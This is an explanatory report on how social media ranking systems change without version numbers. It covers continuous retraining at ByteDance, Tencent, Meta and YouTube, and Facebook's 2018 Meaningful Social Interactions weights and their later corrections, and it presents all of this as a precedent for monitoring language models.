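# Continuously retrained recommender systems as a precedent for monitoring unversioned changes in AI models

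## What ranking systems are and why their changes carry no version numbers

A recommender system, or ranking system, is software that scores items for each user and decides which ones the user sees and in what order. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) fill their feeds this way. Because the order of a feed affects which news people read and which posts spread, the companies, outside researchers and regulators have all tried to find out when a change to a ranking system does harm.

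A feed has no numbered releases, which makes changes to it harder to monitor than changes to most other software. Someone who suspects that release 5.2 of a program broke something can install release 5.1 and compare the two, but a feed's users have no earlier release to install. Meta's *Our approach to explaining ranking*, last updated in December 2023, tells users of Facebook and Instagram that the company's prediction models and their inputs "change frequently". Elon Musk, the owner of X, said in March 2023 that X would update its algorithm "every 24 to 48 hours". *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) contrasts that remark with the company's much rarer publications of code. The same difficulty now arises with language models, since their providers can also change them without notice.

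### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

When a user opens the app, the ranking system gathers candidates. On Facebook, Meta explains, these are the recent posts from the user's friends, Pages and Groups, leaving out posts flagged for breaking the company's rules; recommended posts from strangers join them later. YouTube can in principle recommend any video it holds, so it needs a fast, rough selection step first. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts the usual number of survivors at a few hundred. X in 2023 worked with roughly 1,500 posts per request, about half of them from accounts the user followed, according to Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*

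For every candidate, the system then predicts what this user would do with it: like it, comment, share it, watch it to the end, or hide it. Companies call these measurable actions engagement. Narayanan explains that engagement appeals to companies because clicks and comments give them feedback on every post they show. A company may want satisfied users who come back for years, but it has no good way to connect that goal to the choice of a single post. The predictions come from machine-learning models trained on past behaviour, and they amount to an estimate of how similar users reacted to similar posts. Facebook's Feed uses thousands of input signals and over 100 prediction models. Even so, the predictions are accurate only in aggregate and weak for any one person. Narayanan reports that users engage with less than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok.

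Next the system multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

The two ingredients have different origins. As Li and Gao put it, the probabilities are a forecasting task, while the weights are a judgment by the platform about what each action is worth. In the version that X published in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5. In August 2026 X published weights in which a reply counted for 5.0. A made-up example with two posts shows what such a cut can do, if the weights for likes and retweets stay where they were:

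| | Probability of a like | Probability of a retweet | Probability of a reply | Score with reply weight 13.5 | Score with reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.205 | 0.120 |
| Post B | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.167 | 0.150 |

Post A, which starts more conversations, ranks above post B under the old weight and below it under the new one. The users, posts and predictions are the same in both columns.

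Some weights are negative. X (2026) lists 15 predicted actions in the notes to its published code. Predictions that the user will block, mute or report the author push a post down. Facebook lowers posts that it expects a user to hide, report or answer with an angry reaction.

After computing the sum, the system applies demotions, which are rules that lower the score of content the company judges harmful or of low quality. Multipliers can also serve other purposes. In the X code that Bekavac and Mayer examined, the default settings multiply a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow its author, and by 0.75 again if it is a reply, so a reply from an account the viewer does not follow keeps 56% of its score. The effect of a demotion is hard to predict. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network and lowered the chance that a user would see it. Cutting that chance by 10%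 hardly changed the post's reach, but cutting it by 20% reduced its reach tenfold. He stresses that this is a toy model, but it suggests that the size of a change in the code may be a poor guide to its effect.

Finally the system sorts the posts by score, spreads out posts by the same author, and inserts advertisements.

### Four things that can change

A feed can look different tomorrow because the model has learned new parameters, people have set new weights or rules, engineers have altered the surrounding software, or the posts and users are different. Some of these changes are recorded much better than others.

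Training sets the learned parameters, which are the numbers inside the prediction models. Some companies use online training, which updates a model from live user data while it keeps serving users. Engineers don't choose the individual values, and reading them would reveal almost nothing about how the feed will behave. A useful record is a snapshot, a saved copy of all the parameters at one moment, but outsiders cannot see snapshots of a working feed. X has come closest to sharing one. In May 2026 it released a miniature pre-trained version of its ranking model, with two layers, which anyone can download and run. This version helps people understand the design but does not let them reproduce what X showed its users that month.

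Changes to weights and rules should be easier to track, because a person decides on each of them and a company can log who changed what and when. But outsiders depend on what the company chooses to publish. Bekavac and Mayer found 30 ranking weights in X's repository (its public store of code), all with a default value of zero. X sets the real values while the system runs, and they can differ between groups of users in an experiment. The code therefore shows which actions X can reward, but not which ones it does. When X released a rewritten system in January 2026, *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, an assessment by the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, noted that the weightings again appeared to be missing. X published them in August. Meta discloses less than X. Its June 2023 disclosure, announced in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram*, covers the categories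 of signals and the main predictions for Facebook's Feed. Meta sorts the predictions into three groups by usefulness and lists them alphabetically within each group, but gives no weights.

Companies adjust their weights often, so even a full published table is useful only while someone keeps it current. Narayanan made this point about Twitter's first release in a second essay for the Knight Institute, *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023). Twitter had already changed the published file once by the time he wrote.

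The surrounding software finds candidates, attaches information to them, filters them and lays out the page. Engineers normally keep such code in systems that log every edit, so a company's own record should be good, but the public record of X's code is much thinner. The repository that Bekavac and Mayer audited received two substantive updates after its first release in March 2023, one that July and one in September 2025. The 2025 update added 65,319 lines in a single batch, which shows what changed over two years but not when each change reached users. It also left old code in place, and the auditors counted 36 references to settings that no longer exist, which a less careful reader could have mistaken for parts of the live system. For the rewritten system, Musk promised monthly releases with developer notes on the changes, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported. The notes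 of 15 May 2026 list seven changes under that one date, including new spam classifiers and new sources of candidates.

Changes in content and user behavior can also transform a feed when the company changes nothing. An election adds many political posts to those available for ranking. Creators notice which posts reach many people and make more like them. Many of the posts are public, but the company holds the record of who saw which post, and each user knows only their own feed. Laura Edelson (2025) writes in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* that nearly everything about these feeds except their final output is hidden from the public. The output alone is rarely enough to determine what caused it. Narayanan thinks that complaints such as "the algorithm rewards negativity" and "people are just negative" are usually both half right, because the algorithm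 and its users produce the effect together. He also thinks researchers are not close to observing these feedback loops in full.

A company can also replace a readable rule with a decision made inside a trained model, where outsiders cannot inspect it. X sells a blue check mark by subscription. In the 2023 code, Bekavac and Mayer found an explicit rule that multiplied the scores of subscribers' posts by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for viewers who did not. By 2025 the running code no longer contained that rule. The ranking model now receives the author's subscription status as an input, which may raise or lower the score by an amount that outsiders cannot determine from the code. X says of its 2026 system that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature". This simplifies the software and leaves outsiders with fewer rules to inspect.

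### Unversioned, secret and external change

An unversioned change is a change in a deployed system's behaviour that no public, dated version marks, so others can neither refer to the earlier state nor retrieve it. In their audit of X's code, Bekavac and Mayer tied every claim to one identified state of the repository. A public archive preserves that state, so any reader can fetch the same files and check them, but nobody can do the same for the feed that X served on that day.

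A company can publicly announce an unversioned change. X, for example, announced that it would switch to a recommender based on Grok, its own language model. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* reports that in January 2026 the Commission extended an investigation to cover the effects of the switch. The investigation falls under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that makes very large platforms assess the risks of their services. Outsiders can learn from such an announcement what to examine, but it doesn't give them the old feed to compare with the new one. A company could also issue a new version number without saying what it altered, and outsiders could then find the difference by testing both versions.

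A change in the world outside the system can look the same on screen as a change to the system itself. Suppose the share of angry posts in people's feeds doubles within a week. The company may have raised the weight of comments, or people may have posted more angry content that week. A clean test would be to run last week's system on this week's posts and users. If the share doubles there too, a ranking change did not cause the increase. Outsiders cannot run this test because they have no version of last week's system to call up.

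Companies can estimate the effect of a change with an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users the changed system and compares them with users of the unchanged one. Because both groups are compared over the same week, a difference too large to be chance comes from the change.

These tests are also one reason a feed has no single version at any given moment. During a test, the company runs at least two ranking systems side by side, and a large company runs many tests at once. The X code contains an option, off by default, to vary the ranking weights at random by user and by day. A version number for "the algorithm" would therefore have to refer to one user's feed at one time.

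A company could store, with each feed it serves, a label for the model snapshot, the values of the weights and the state of the code. Bekavac and Mayer ask for part of this, namely public releases "versioned in step with production" and the real values of the weights. They also name the two usual reasons for refusing, which are trade secrets and the fear that manipulators will use the details to get around the rules. Narayanan rejects the worry about competitors, because the big platforms' methods are very similar and their engineers already present them at conferences. The fear of manipulation is more reasonable, and Meta gives it as a reason for saying little about the signals it uses to spot problematic posts. But it is a reason to withhold the content of certain rules, and a company could still publish a dated notice that the weights had changed, which would help researchers a good deal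 and spammers very little.

### Why the comparison with language models arises

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, also reaches its users through several layers. Training produces the parameters. The provider then adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's own words, and may add a router that sends some questions to a small, cheap model and others to a larger one. Developers who build products on a model choose it by name, using either a pinned version, which is meant to stay fixed, or an alias, whose underlying model the provider may replace. Language models therefore have version numbers of a sort, which feeds lack, but the numbers cover only part of what people use. A provider can rewrite the system prompt, adjust the router or point an alias at a new model at any time, and people who use a chatbot in an app often have no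 pinned version to choose. If the chatbot seems more flattering or less careful than it did last month, they have no earlier state to go back to, just like people who suspect that their feed has changed. That is why people now ask whether the history of feeds, where companies and researchers have faced this problem for years, can serve as a guide. Companies are also starting to combine the two technologies. X already ranks posts with a model built on Grok, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on the company's earnings call for the last quarter of 2025 that Meta was working on merging language models with the recommendation systems behind Facebook and Instagram.

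## How a ranking model is retrained while it is in use

The learned parameters of a ranking model can change every minute, far more often than engineers edit its weights by hand or rewrite the surrounding code. Outsiders know about this mainly from papers engineers write about their own systems. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) gives one of the most detailed accounts. It describes a system of the same name that keeps training a model while the model serves users. Most of the team that built it worked at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok.

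Monolith is retrained while in use because people's interests shift quickly. Patterns in language hardly change over a lifetime, but a user can lose interest in a topic within minutes. This kind of shift in the data, called concept drift, makes a model trained on last month's behaviour steadily worse at predicting today's. Monolith is first trained in batches on stored records, then trained online once it is in service.

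### From a click to a changed parameter

The model has two kinds of parameters, embeddings and the weights of a shared neural network. An embedding is a list of numbers for one user or item, and training adjusts it as data about that user or item arrives. The network combines the embeddings into predictions. Embeddings make up most of the model, which is usually several terabytes in size.

When a user likes a video, Monolith writes the like to one data stream. A second stream carries the features, which are the facts about the user and the video that the model takes as inputs. A program called a joiner matches the like to its features by a key unique to each request, and the pair becomes a training example. A shopper may buy a product days after first seeing it, so the joiner stores unmatched features on disk.

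Worker machines read the finished examples, calculate how the parameters should change to predict them better, and send the changes to the training servers. A separate group of servers produces users' feeds from another copy of the model and must keep running while new parameters arrive. Monolith keeps a list of the embeddings that have changed since the last transfer and sends only those to this second group, about once a minute. Replacing the whole copy each time would be slow and would need twice the memory.

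Liu and colleagues work out the load for a minute in which 100,000 embeddings change, each made of 1,024 numbers of four bytes:

100,000 × 1,024 × 4 bytes ≈ 400 MB per minute

A four-terabyte model is about 10,000 times that size. The shared network changes more slowly, so Monolith sends it only once a day, when traffic is low, such as at midnight. The training servers also save a full snapshot once a day.

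### The states that nobody saved

At six in the evening, a user's feed comes from embeddings that are about a minute old and a shared network that is 18 hours old. The training servers never held that combination, because they continuously update both parts together. With one transfer a minute, the serving model passes through as many as 1,440 states a day, but the company saves only one snapshot. That snapshot may not match any model that served users, because it copies the training servers, where the shared network is usually newer. Monolith also deletes the embeddings of users and items that have been inactive for a set time.

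The system changes every minute, and the team at first expected to need more than one snapshot a day, but they saw almost no loss in prediction quality with daily snapshots. They explained this with an example in which 1,000 servers share the parameters and each has a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day. One server would then fail about every ten days. If 15 million daily users were spread evenly across the servers, that server would hold the embeddings of 15,000 of them, and the company would lose one day of learning about those users.

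This is a good argument about hardware failures, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the feed promoted certain videos on a Tuesday afternoon, because they need the model as it was then.

### What faster updates are worth

Liu and colleagues measured the benefit with AUC (area under the curve), a standard score for predictions. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen advertisement that a user clicked a higher score than a randomly chosen one that a user ignored. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect model gives 100%. The researchers took seven days of public click data from the advertising company Criteo, trained a model on the first five days, and fed it the last two in pieces. The model predicted the clicks in each piece before learning from it.

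| Time between updates | AUC with online training | AUC with batch training only | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% | 0.24 |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% | 0.34 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% | 0.37 |

Each shorter interval gave better results, but going from one hour to 30 minutes added only 0.02 points, and the test did not go down to one minute. ByteDance also ran a live A/B test on an advertising model, in which online training improved AUC by between 14% and 18% over seven days compared with batch training. This effect is far larger than the Criteo result, but the two are hard to compare because the paper gives neither the underlying scores nor the age of the batch model. Because the A/B test compared only online and batch training, it also doesn't show how much the last few minutes of delay reduce performance.

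*Ekko* (Sima, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system at Tencent, the company behind WeChat, that spreads parameter changes to data centres around the world in 2.4 seconds on average. For 15 days, the team ran two copies of a short-video ranking model, each with 1% of the traffic, and delayed the training data of one copy by 20 minutes. Users of the up-to-date copy spent 1.68% more time browsing videos, and 2.17% more of them clicked on comments. The team regards gains of 1% to 3% as significant in a system that engineers have already tuned heavily. *QuickUpdate* (Matam, Ramezani and colleagues, 2024) reports that a large model at Meta lost more than 0.6% of its accuracy if its updates arrived seven hours late. By comparison, Meta had allowed a loss of less than 0.01% when it designed its methods for saving and compressing models.

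These figures help explain why companies accept a model that keeps changing, but they all measure prediction or engagement, not whether users are better off.

### What TikTok, Meta and YouTube run

The only product that the Monolith paper names is BytePlus Recommend, which ByteDance sells to other businesses. The paper may also describe TikTok's own feed, as many readers have assumed, but the public evidence for this is indirect. Fortune (2026) reported that TikTok's new US joint venture would retrain the recommendation algorithms using only US data. According to a statement on the website of the investment firm Silver Lake, the venture will "retrain, test, and update" the algorithm in Oracle's cloud. Neither source gives a retraining interval. ByteDance also helped fund *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025), which proposes computing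 updates on the machines that serve recommendations. Kuaishou, a rival short-video app, has disclosed more. *KuaiFormer* (2024) reports that a model choosing candidates for Kuaishou's largest feed receives new parameters at intervals of minutes. TikTok is probably not much slower.

According to Meta's *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (2025), changes learned in training took three to six hours to reach users in 2021 and 2022. By 2023 the delay was 10 to 30 minutes, and since 2024 it has been about one minute. The size of the updates was part of the difficulty. Matam and colleagues found that ten minutes of training altered 58% of one large model, which was too much to send around the world each time. Meta's engineers can therefore send only the most important 10% of the parameters and leave the rest until a later full update, so the serving model mixes old and new parameters for up to about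 half an hour. Meta found that for many recommendation models, the age of the parameters matters more than whether they all come from the same moment. Matam and colleagues measured a gain in accuracy from the mixing.

YouTube first dealt with the problem differently, by giving its model the age of each training example as an extra input. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a model that learned from several weeks of viewing. Without the age input, such a model tends to predict a video's average popularity over those weeks, which is wrong for a video that went viral yesterday. When the model served users, the engineers set the age to zero, so it in effect predicted what people would watch at the end of those weeks.

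More recent papers also describe continuous training at YouTube. *Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ranking model for the YouTube Music homepage trains continuously on the past four weeks of data. The company ships a new version "on a regular cadence", but the paper doesn't give the interval. *Learned Ranking Function* (2024) describes another YouTube model, which combines separate predictions into a ranking and learns from the past few days of data. YouTube also uses an adapted version of Gemini, Google's language model, to propose videos. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) reports that this version trains on about 250 million new examples a day, with no planned stopping point.

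A model trained on a moving window of data can change even when no engineer has altered it. Data from an election week, for example, may shift the model when it enters a four-week window and again when it drops out. Retrained models also lose patterns learned from older data. *Memento* (2026) describes how Meta's advertising models keep such patterns by retrieving old examples that resemble recent ones and training on them again.

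### When a model learns from its own choices

A ranking model learns only from items that it, or another part of the system, selected to show. Ranganathan and colleagues describe the resulting feedback loop. The model ranks familiar songs highly, listeners see and play them, and the next round of training uses those plays as evidence that familiar songs should rank highly. New songs get few chances to receive the plays that would raise their rank.

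An error in a ranking model can last. Suppose listeners would play a new song one time in ten. If the system shows it ten times, the chance that nobody plays it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the model then stops showing the song, it will never receive the data that would correct its mistake. Language models that providers adjust with user feedback can enter a similar loop.

The loop can also undo a deliberate correction. Ranganathan and colleagues tested a rule that multiplied the scores of songs and albums less than seven days old, showing each version of the homepage to millions of daily visitors for two weeks. New releases appeared much more often in the first days, so measuring the rule only on its first day would have shown a large effect. Their exposure then fell sharply and was back to normal within a few days. Over the whole test, engagement with new releases did not change significantly.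 The retrained model had learned that the boosted items drew few plays for the number of times people saw them. Separate rules that demote overexposed items had reacted even faster, and the test does not show how much the retraining and these rules each contributed to the drop.

The engineers conclude that retraining can neutralise any such rule if its results enter the training data. Their own results suggest that this is too strong. A second boost, for items whose predicted appeal was uncertain, raised engagement with releases from the past day by 7.75% over the two weeks. Much of that gain may have had another cause, because engagement with those releases still rose by 5.32% when the engineers added only the component that estimates uncertainty, without using its output. They offer three possible explanations and do not choose between them. In a change log, they would have listed the addition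 of this component as having no effect on the ranking.

Sometimes the model that judges the results is retrained too. Kuaishou's live-stream advertising system, which serves an app with more than 400 million daily users, uses one model to propose streams and a second, the reward model, to estimate their value. According to *TAGR* (2026), both learn from the same stream of user data. If user behaviour shifts, the reward model's scoring can shift too, so a steady score is weak evidence that the feed has stayed the same.

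### What a company can roll back

Fast updates leave little time for testing. Meta offers the owners of its models three options. They can test an update for tens of minutes and then try it on 10% of the serving machines for another 15 minutes. They can run a lighter check that takes a few minutes. Or they can release updates immediately after basic checks and rely on fast rollback, on the assumption that failures are rare and do less harm than the gains from speed are worth. Full model replacements go through the first option, but some owners choose the third for partial updates.

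Tencent's Ekko also sends updates without testing them first. To catch bad updates, it runs a baseline model that learns from data several minutes older and serves less than 1% of the traffic. If the current model does clearly worse on measures such as clicks and viewing time, Ekko moves users to a healthy model and restores the damaged one. In a test, restoring the model to its state one minute earlier took 6.4 seconds, because Ekko reloaded only the parameters that had changed. Reloading a full saved copy took 1,157 seconds. Neither figure includes the time to detect the fault.

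This comparison works well against a sudden failure, such as a batch of corrupted data, but poorly against harm that builds up over months, because the baseline is only minutes behind the model and drifts with it. If the harm increases clicks and viewing time, it will show up as an improvement.

A company can restore a model's state from months ago only if it kept a snapshot, and an old snapshot performs badly. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) reports that a six-month-old copy of one advertising model lost 3.40 points of its predictive gain. That copy would also lack information about users and items added since. Rebuilding a lost state from the logs is also unreliable. *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations* (2022) explains that large systems apply updates in only roughly chronological order, so a second run on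 the same data can end with different parameters.

Restoring the old parameters also does not undo the faulty model's effects. The logs still contain people's reactions to what it showed them, and the restored model will learn from those reactions unless engineers remove them. Other models may also have learned directly from the faulty one. *Methodologies for Improving Modern Industrial Recommender Systems* (2023) warns that when a company trains an earlier selection stage to imitate the ranking model, the ranking model's mistakes can contaminate the earlier stage's training data. Engineers would then have to find and repair the problems in both. Meanwhile, creators may have changed what they make, and users may have changed whom they follow. A company can return a hand-set weight, like those Facebook changed in 2018, to its old value in seconds, but the weight will then be applied to the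 predictions of a different model, for people whose habits have changed.

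## Facebook's 2018 Meaningful Social Interactions change

On 11 January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would start to favour posts likely to get friends and relatives talking to each other. The company would measure success by Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI), a weighted count of comments, shares, reactions and likes. People chose these weights, wrote them down and knew the launch date, whereas retraining can change a model's parameters without anyone deciding to change them. That should have made the effects fairly easy to monitor. Facebook's staff saw signs of harm within the first year, but the company took more than two years to correct the parts those staff blamed most.

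Facebook announced the goal but kept the weights secret. Outsiders know them because Frances Haugen, who had worked on the company's Civic Integrity team, leaked more than 1,300 internal documents in 2021. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists the documents that the news site Gizmodo has published, and reporters elsewhere have quoted from others.

### Two reasons for the change

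In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, wrote that Facebook would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher up. He warned publishers and businesses that their Pages would lose reach, especially if people seldom commented on their posts. Facebook would also keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting. Mark Zuckerberg justified the change on the grounds of users' well-being, citing research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with others. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

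Hagey and Horwitz reported that Facebook staff also discussed a commercial reason for the change internally (*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Wall Street Journal, September 2021). Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and for years people had been writing fewer posts of their own. Facebook's teams never fully explained the decline, but they suspected that professional video was crowding out personal posts.

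The two reasons are compatible, since people may well leave an app that is bad for them, but they require different measurements. A company can count comments to see whether engagement has recovered, but it can't use that count to distinguish a friendly exchange from a quarrel.

### How Facebook chose the weights

Facebook settled on the new goal in November 2017 and wanted the weights by the end of the year. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, an October 2021 CNN report by Metz, quotes an internal note about how to set them rigorously "in a little over one month". Staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the kinds of feedback they found meaningful. The weights also partly reflected what kept people posting, because staff estimated how much more people posted when they received more feedback, using earlier experiments in which some posts had received a few extra likes or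 comments.

The survey respondents cared more about who interacted with them than about how. Many put a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Facebook still gave some reshares the highest number of points:

| Action | Points in the first half of 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji (love, haha, wow, sad or angry), or a reshare without added text | 5 |
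| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it contained at least five different tokens (roughly, words). A photo or video could also make a message or reshare significant. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A spokeswoman said that before launch the company tested the scale three times, at various strengths, on a subset of users.

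The points measured interactions that had already happened. Narayanan infers in his first Knight First Amendment Institute essay that, to rank posts, Facebook probably used the points as weights in the usual sum of predicted probabilities, then adjusted the result for how close the user was to the person who posted. He notes that a model trained on engagement would learn any preference for friends' posts without this adjustment. He therefore reads it as a deliberate attempt to favour friends even if Facebook lost some short-term engagement, which suggests that the company took its stated aim seriously.

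A hypothetical example shows how the weights worked. Post A is a holiday photo that people like but seldom discuss. Post B is a political post that gets fewer likes but provokes some anger and a few long comments.

| | Likes (weight 1) | Angry reactions (weight 5) | Significant comments (weight 30) | Score | Score with anger at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
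| Post B | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.43 | 0.33 |

Post B scores more than four times as high as post A. It would still score more than three times as high if angry reactions counted for nothing, because most of its points come from comments. The comment weight matters more in this example than the angry emoji's weight, though the emoji later became much more famous.

The example simplifies the real formula, which included more actions, demotions and the adjustment for relationships. If strangers supplied all of B's interactions and the relationship multiplier of 0.3 applied, B would score 0.129 with the angry reactions and 0.099 without them, so it would rank above A only with the angry reactions.

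### What the staff noticed, and when

In 2017, before it adopted MSI, Facebook gave reactions five times the weight of a like. One employee asked whether this would put more controversial than agreeable posts into the feed (Nieman Lab, 2021), and a colleague answered that it was possible. Both were guessing, since the company had no data yet, but the hypothesis turned out to be right.

The first evidence came from users. Hagey and Horwitz report that data scientists surveyed people repeatedly in the summer of 2018, about six months after the launch, and found that many thought their feeds had become worse. Such a decline is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which weight caused it.

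That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive posts were now the ones that spread. He pointed to BuzzFeed's "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and articles about animals had trouble reaching anyone, and he wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Peretti had a business interest in complaining, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018. Other publishers had lost more, including Breitbart (46%) and the local news site Topix (53%).

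In November 2018 a Facebook researcher found in the company's data that posts linking to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and websites got more clicks when they had more negative comments. This correlation doesn't show that the comments caused the clicks, since a provocative article can attract both. But it made Peretti's complaint harder to dismiss as one publisher's grievance. The researcher also predicted that some publishers would exploit the pattern for profit.

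After a research trip to the European Union, two Facebook researchers wrote in April 2019 that political parties in several countries blamed the new ranking for making politics worse. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid such attacks but "you use what works". These accounts came from interviews with people who might prefer to blame an algorithm for their own tactics.

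Facebook's data scientists produced firmer evidence in 2019 by comparing reactions across types of content. They found that angry reactions were much more common on political and health misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post report (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). This finding didn't depend on anyone's complaint, and it pointed to a weight that engineers could change.

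### The corrections

Facebook lowered the weight of the angry reaction in three steps. In 2018 it cut the weight of all five reactions from 5 to 4. In 2020 it cut them all to 1.5, partly because research had found that people disliked getting angry reactions to their posts. It then set anger to 0 and raised love and sad to 2, a change that an internal post dated 15 September 2020 planned for about 1 October.

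Staff had proposed a similar correction much earlier. By July 2019 they were circulating a plan to count several reactions as a single like or as nothing. Managers dropped a worldwide version at the last minute because they did not want to distinguish between emotions. Some employees had reasonably urged caution, arguing that anger is a basic human emotion and that protest movements against corrupt governments may depend on it. The final choice was based partly on public relations. According to a July 2020 document that Metz quotes, staff asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

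After the change to zero, Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, graphic violence and disturbing content. Users were as active as before.

A second correction concerned reshares. Facebook's ranking included a term called downstream MSI, which moved a post up a person's feed if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting posts that had travelled beyond the original author's friends and followers, and others later focused on the downstream term. Early tests on political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook cut the term for those two categories in spring 2020.

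Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, then proposed a wider change. She wrote in April 2020 that Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook would therefore judge the fix partly by its effect on MSI, the metric her team suspected of causing harm.

The correction applied only to political and health posts, so Facebook needed software to recognise them. In an undated internal note, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, employees warned that the classifier for political posts missed many of them in countries at risk of violence. They planned a one-month test in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States. Three groups, each with 1% of users, would get different limits on viral posts, including the removal of downstream share MSI from all content, and another 1% would be the control group.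 In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

Narayanan suspects another correction in 2020 may have backfired. Facebook cut the weight of reshares to 1.5 but left the weight of comments high, which would have given posts that start arguments an even greater advantage. He says nobody outside the company can be sure without more documents.

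### Scores without an upper limit

Facebook also relied on demotions, which lowered the scores of harmful posts to limit their spread. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that ranking scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few reached as much as a billion. A typical demotion halved a post's score, which was enough to push an ordinary post far down the feed, but a post with a billion points still had 500 million and stayed at the top. One employee worried that civic demotions were not working.

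Halving worked for most posts but failed for the few with the highest scores, which users were also most likely to see. Someone who checked only typical posts would have missed this fault.

Merrill and Oremus report that Facebook often gave new features very high weights to encourage people to use them. The weight of a live video could reach 600 times the normal value, and according to one internal document, this was partly responsible for the extremely fast spread of several low-quality videos. Facebook capped the weight at 60 times the normal value only after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, as one of its temporary emergency "break-glass" measures.

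### Time to notice and time to act

The dates separate the time Facebook took to find a problem from the time it then took to change the ranking. For comparison, Metz reports that in April 2018 the company found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook daily on Android phones. By the end of September, it had identified 11 countries where it balanced MSI with more video.

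| Problem | Start | Documented evidence or proposal | Correction | Time to notice | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer daily Android users in India | January 2018 | April 2018 | By September 2018, mixed strategy in 11 countries | 3 months | Up to 5 months |
| Harmful posts spreading through reshares | January 2018 | April 2019 | Spring 2020, political and health posts only | 15 months | About 12 months |
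| Extra weight for angry reactions | 2017 | July 2019 | September 2020 | About 2 years | 14 months |

How long Facebook took to notice the problem, and then to act on it, depends on what counts as noticing. The November 2018 memo on negative comments came 10 months after the change, and Facebook took about 17 more months to cut downstream MSI. If the employee's early question about reactions counts, the company suspected the problem almost immediately, and nearly all of the delay came after that.

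Facebook responded faster to the loss of users than to the harmful posts. Companies routinely track daily users, but finding the link between angry reactions and misinformation took a special study. Better detection would have removed only part of the delay, because more than a year passed between employees' proposal to lower the weight of angry reactions and the eventual change, which did not measurably reduce activity on Facebook.

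### Facebook's reply and the strength of the evidence

Facebook disputed the press accounts. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then the company's vice president of global affairs, accused the newspaper of quoting selectively. He argued that researchers propose many fixes and that some do more damage than they prevent, so rejecting one does not mean ignoring the research. Facebook's later experience partly supports him. Narayanan describes a model from early 2021 that demoted posts of the kind users had called "bad for the world". It reduced objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker version. This was a real trade-off for the company, although people were not necessarily worse off for opening the app less.

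Researchers inside Facebook also found benefits from MSI. Posts from close friends and relatives were more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful. Tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. In Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, a spokesperson said that engaging with friends and family on Facebook was better for people's well-being than the alternative. The spokesperson also denied that a ranking change was "the source of the world's divisions", since some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. That is a fair answer to the broadest accusations, but it doesn't address the data scientists' narrower claim that the new ranking had unhealthy side effects on political posts and news.

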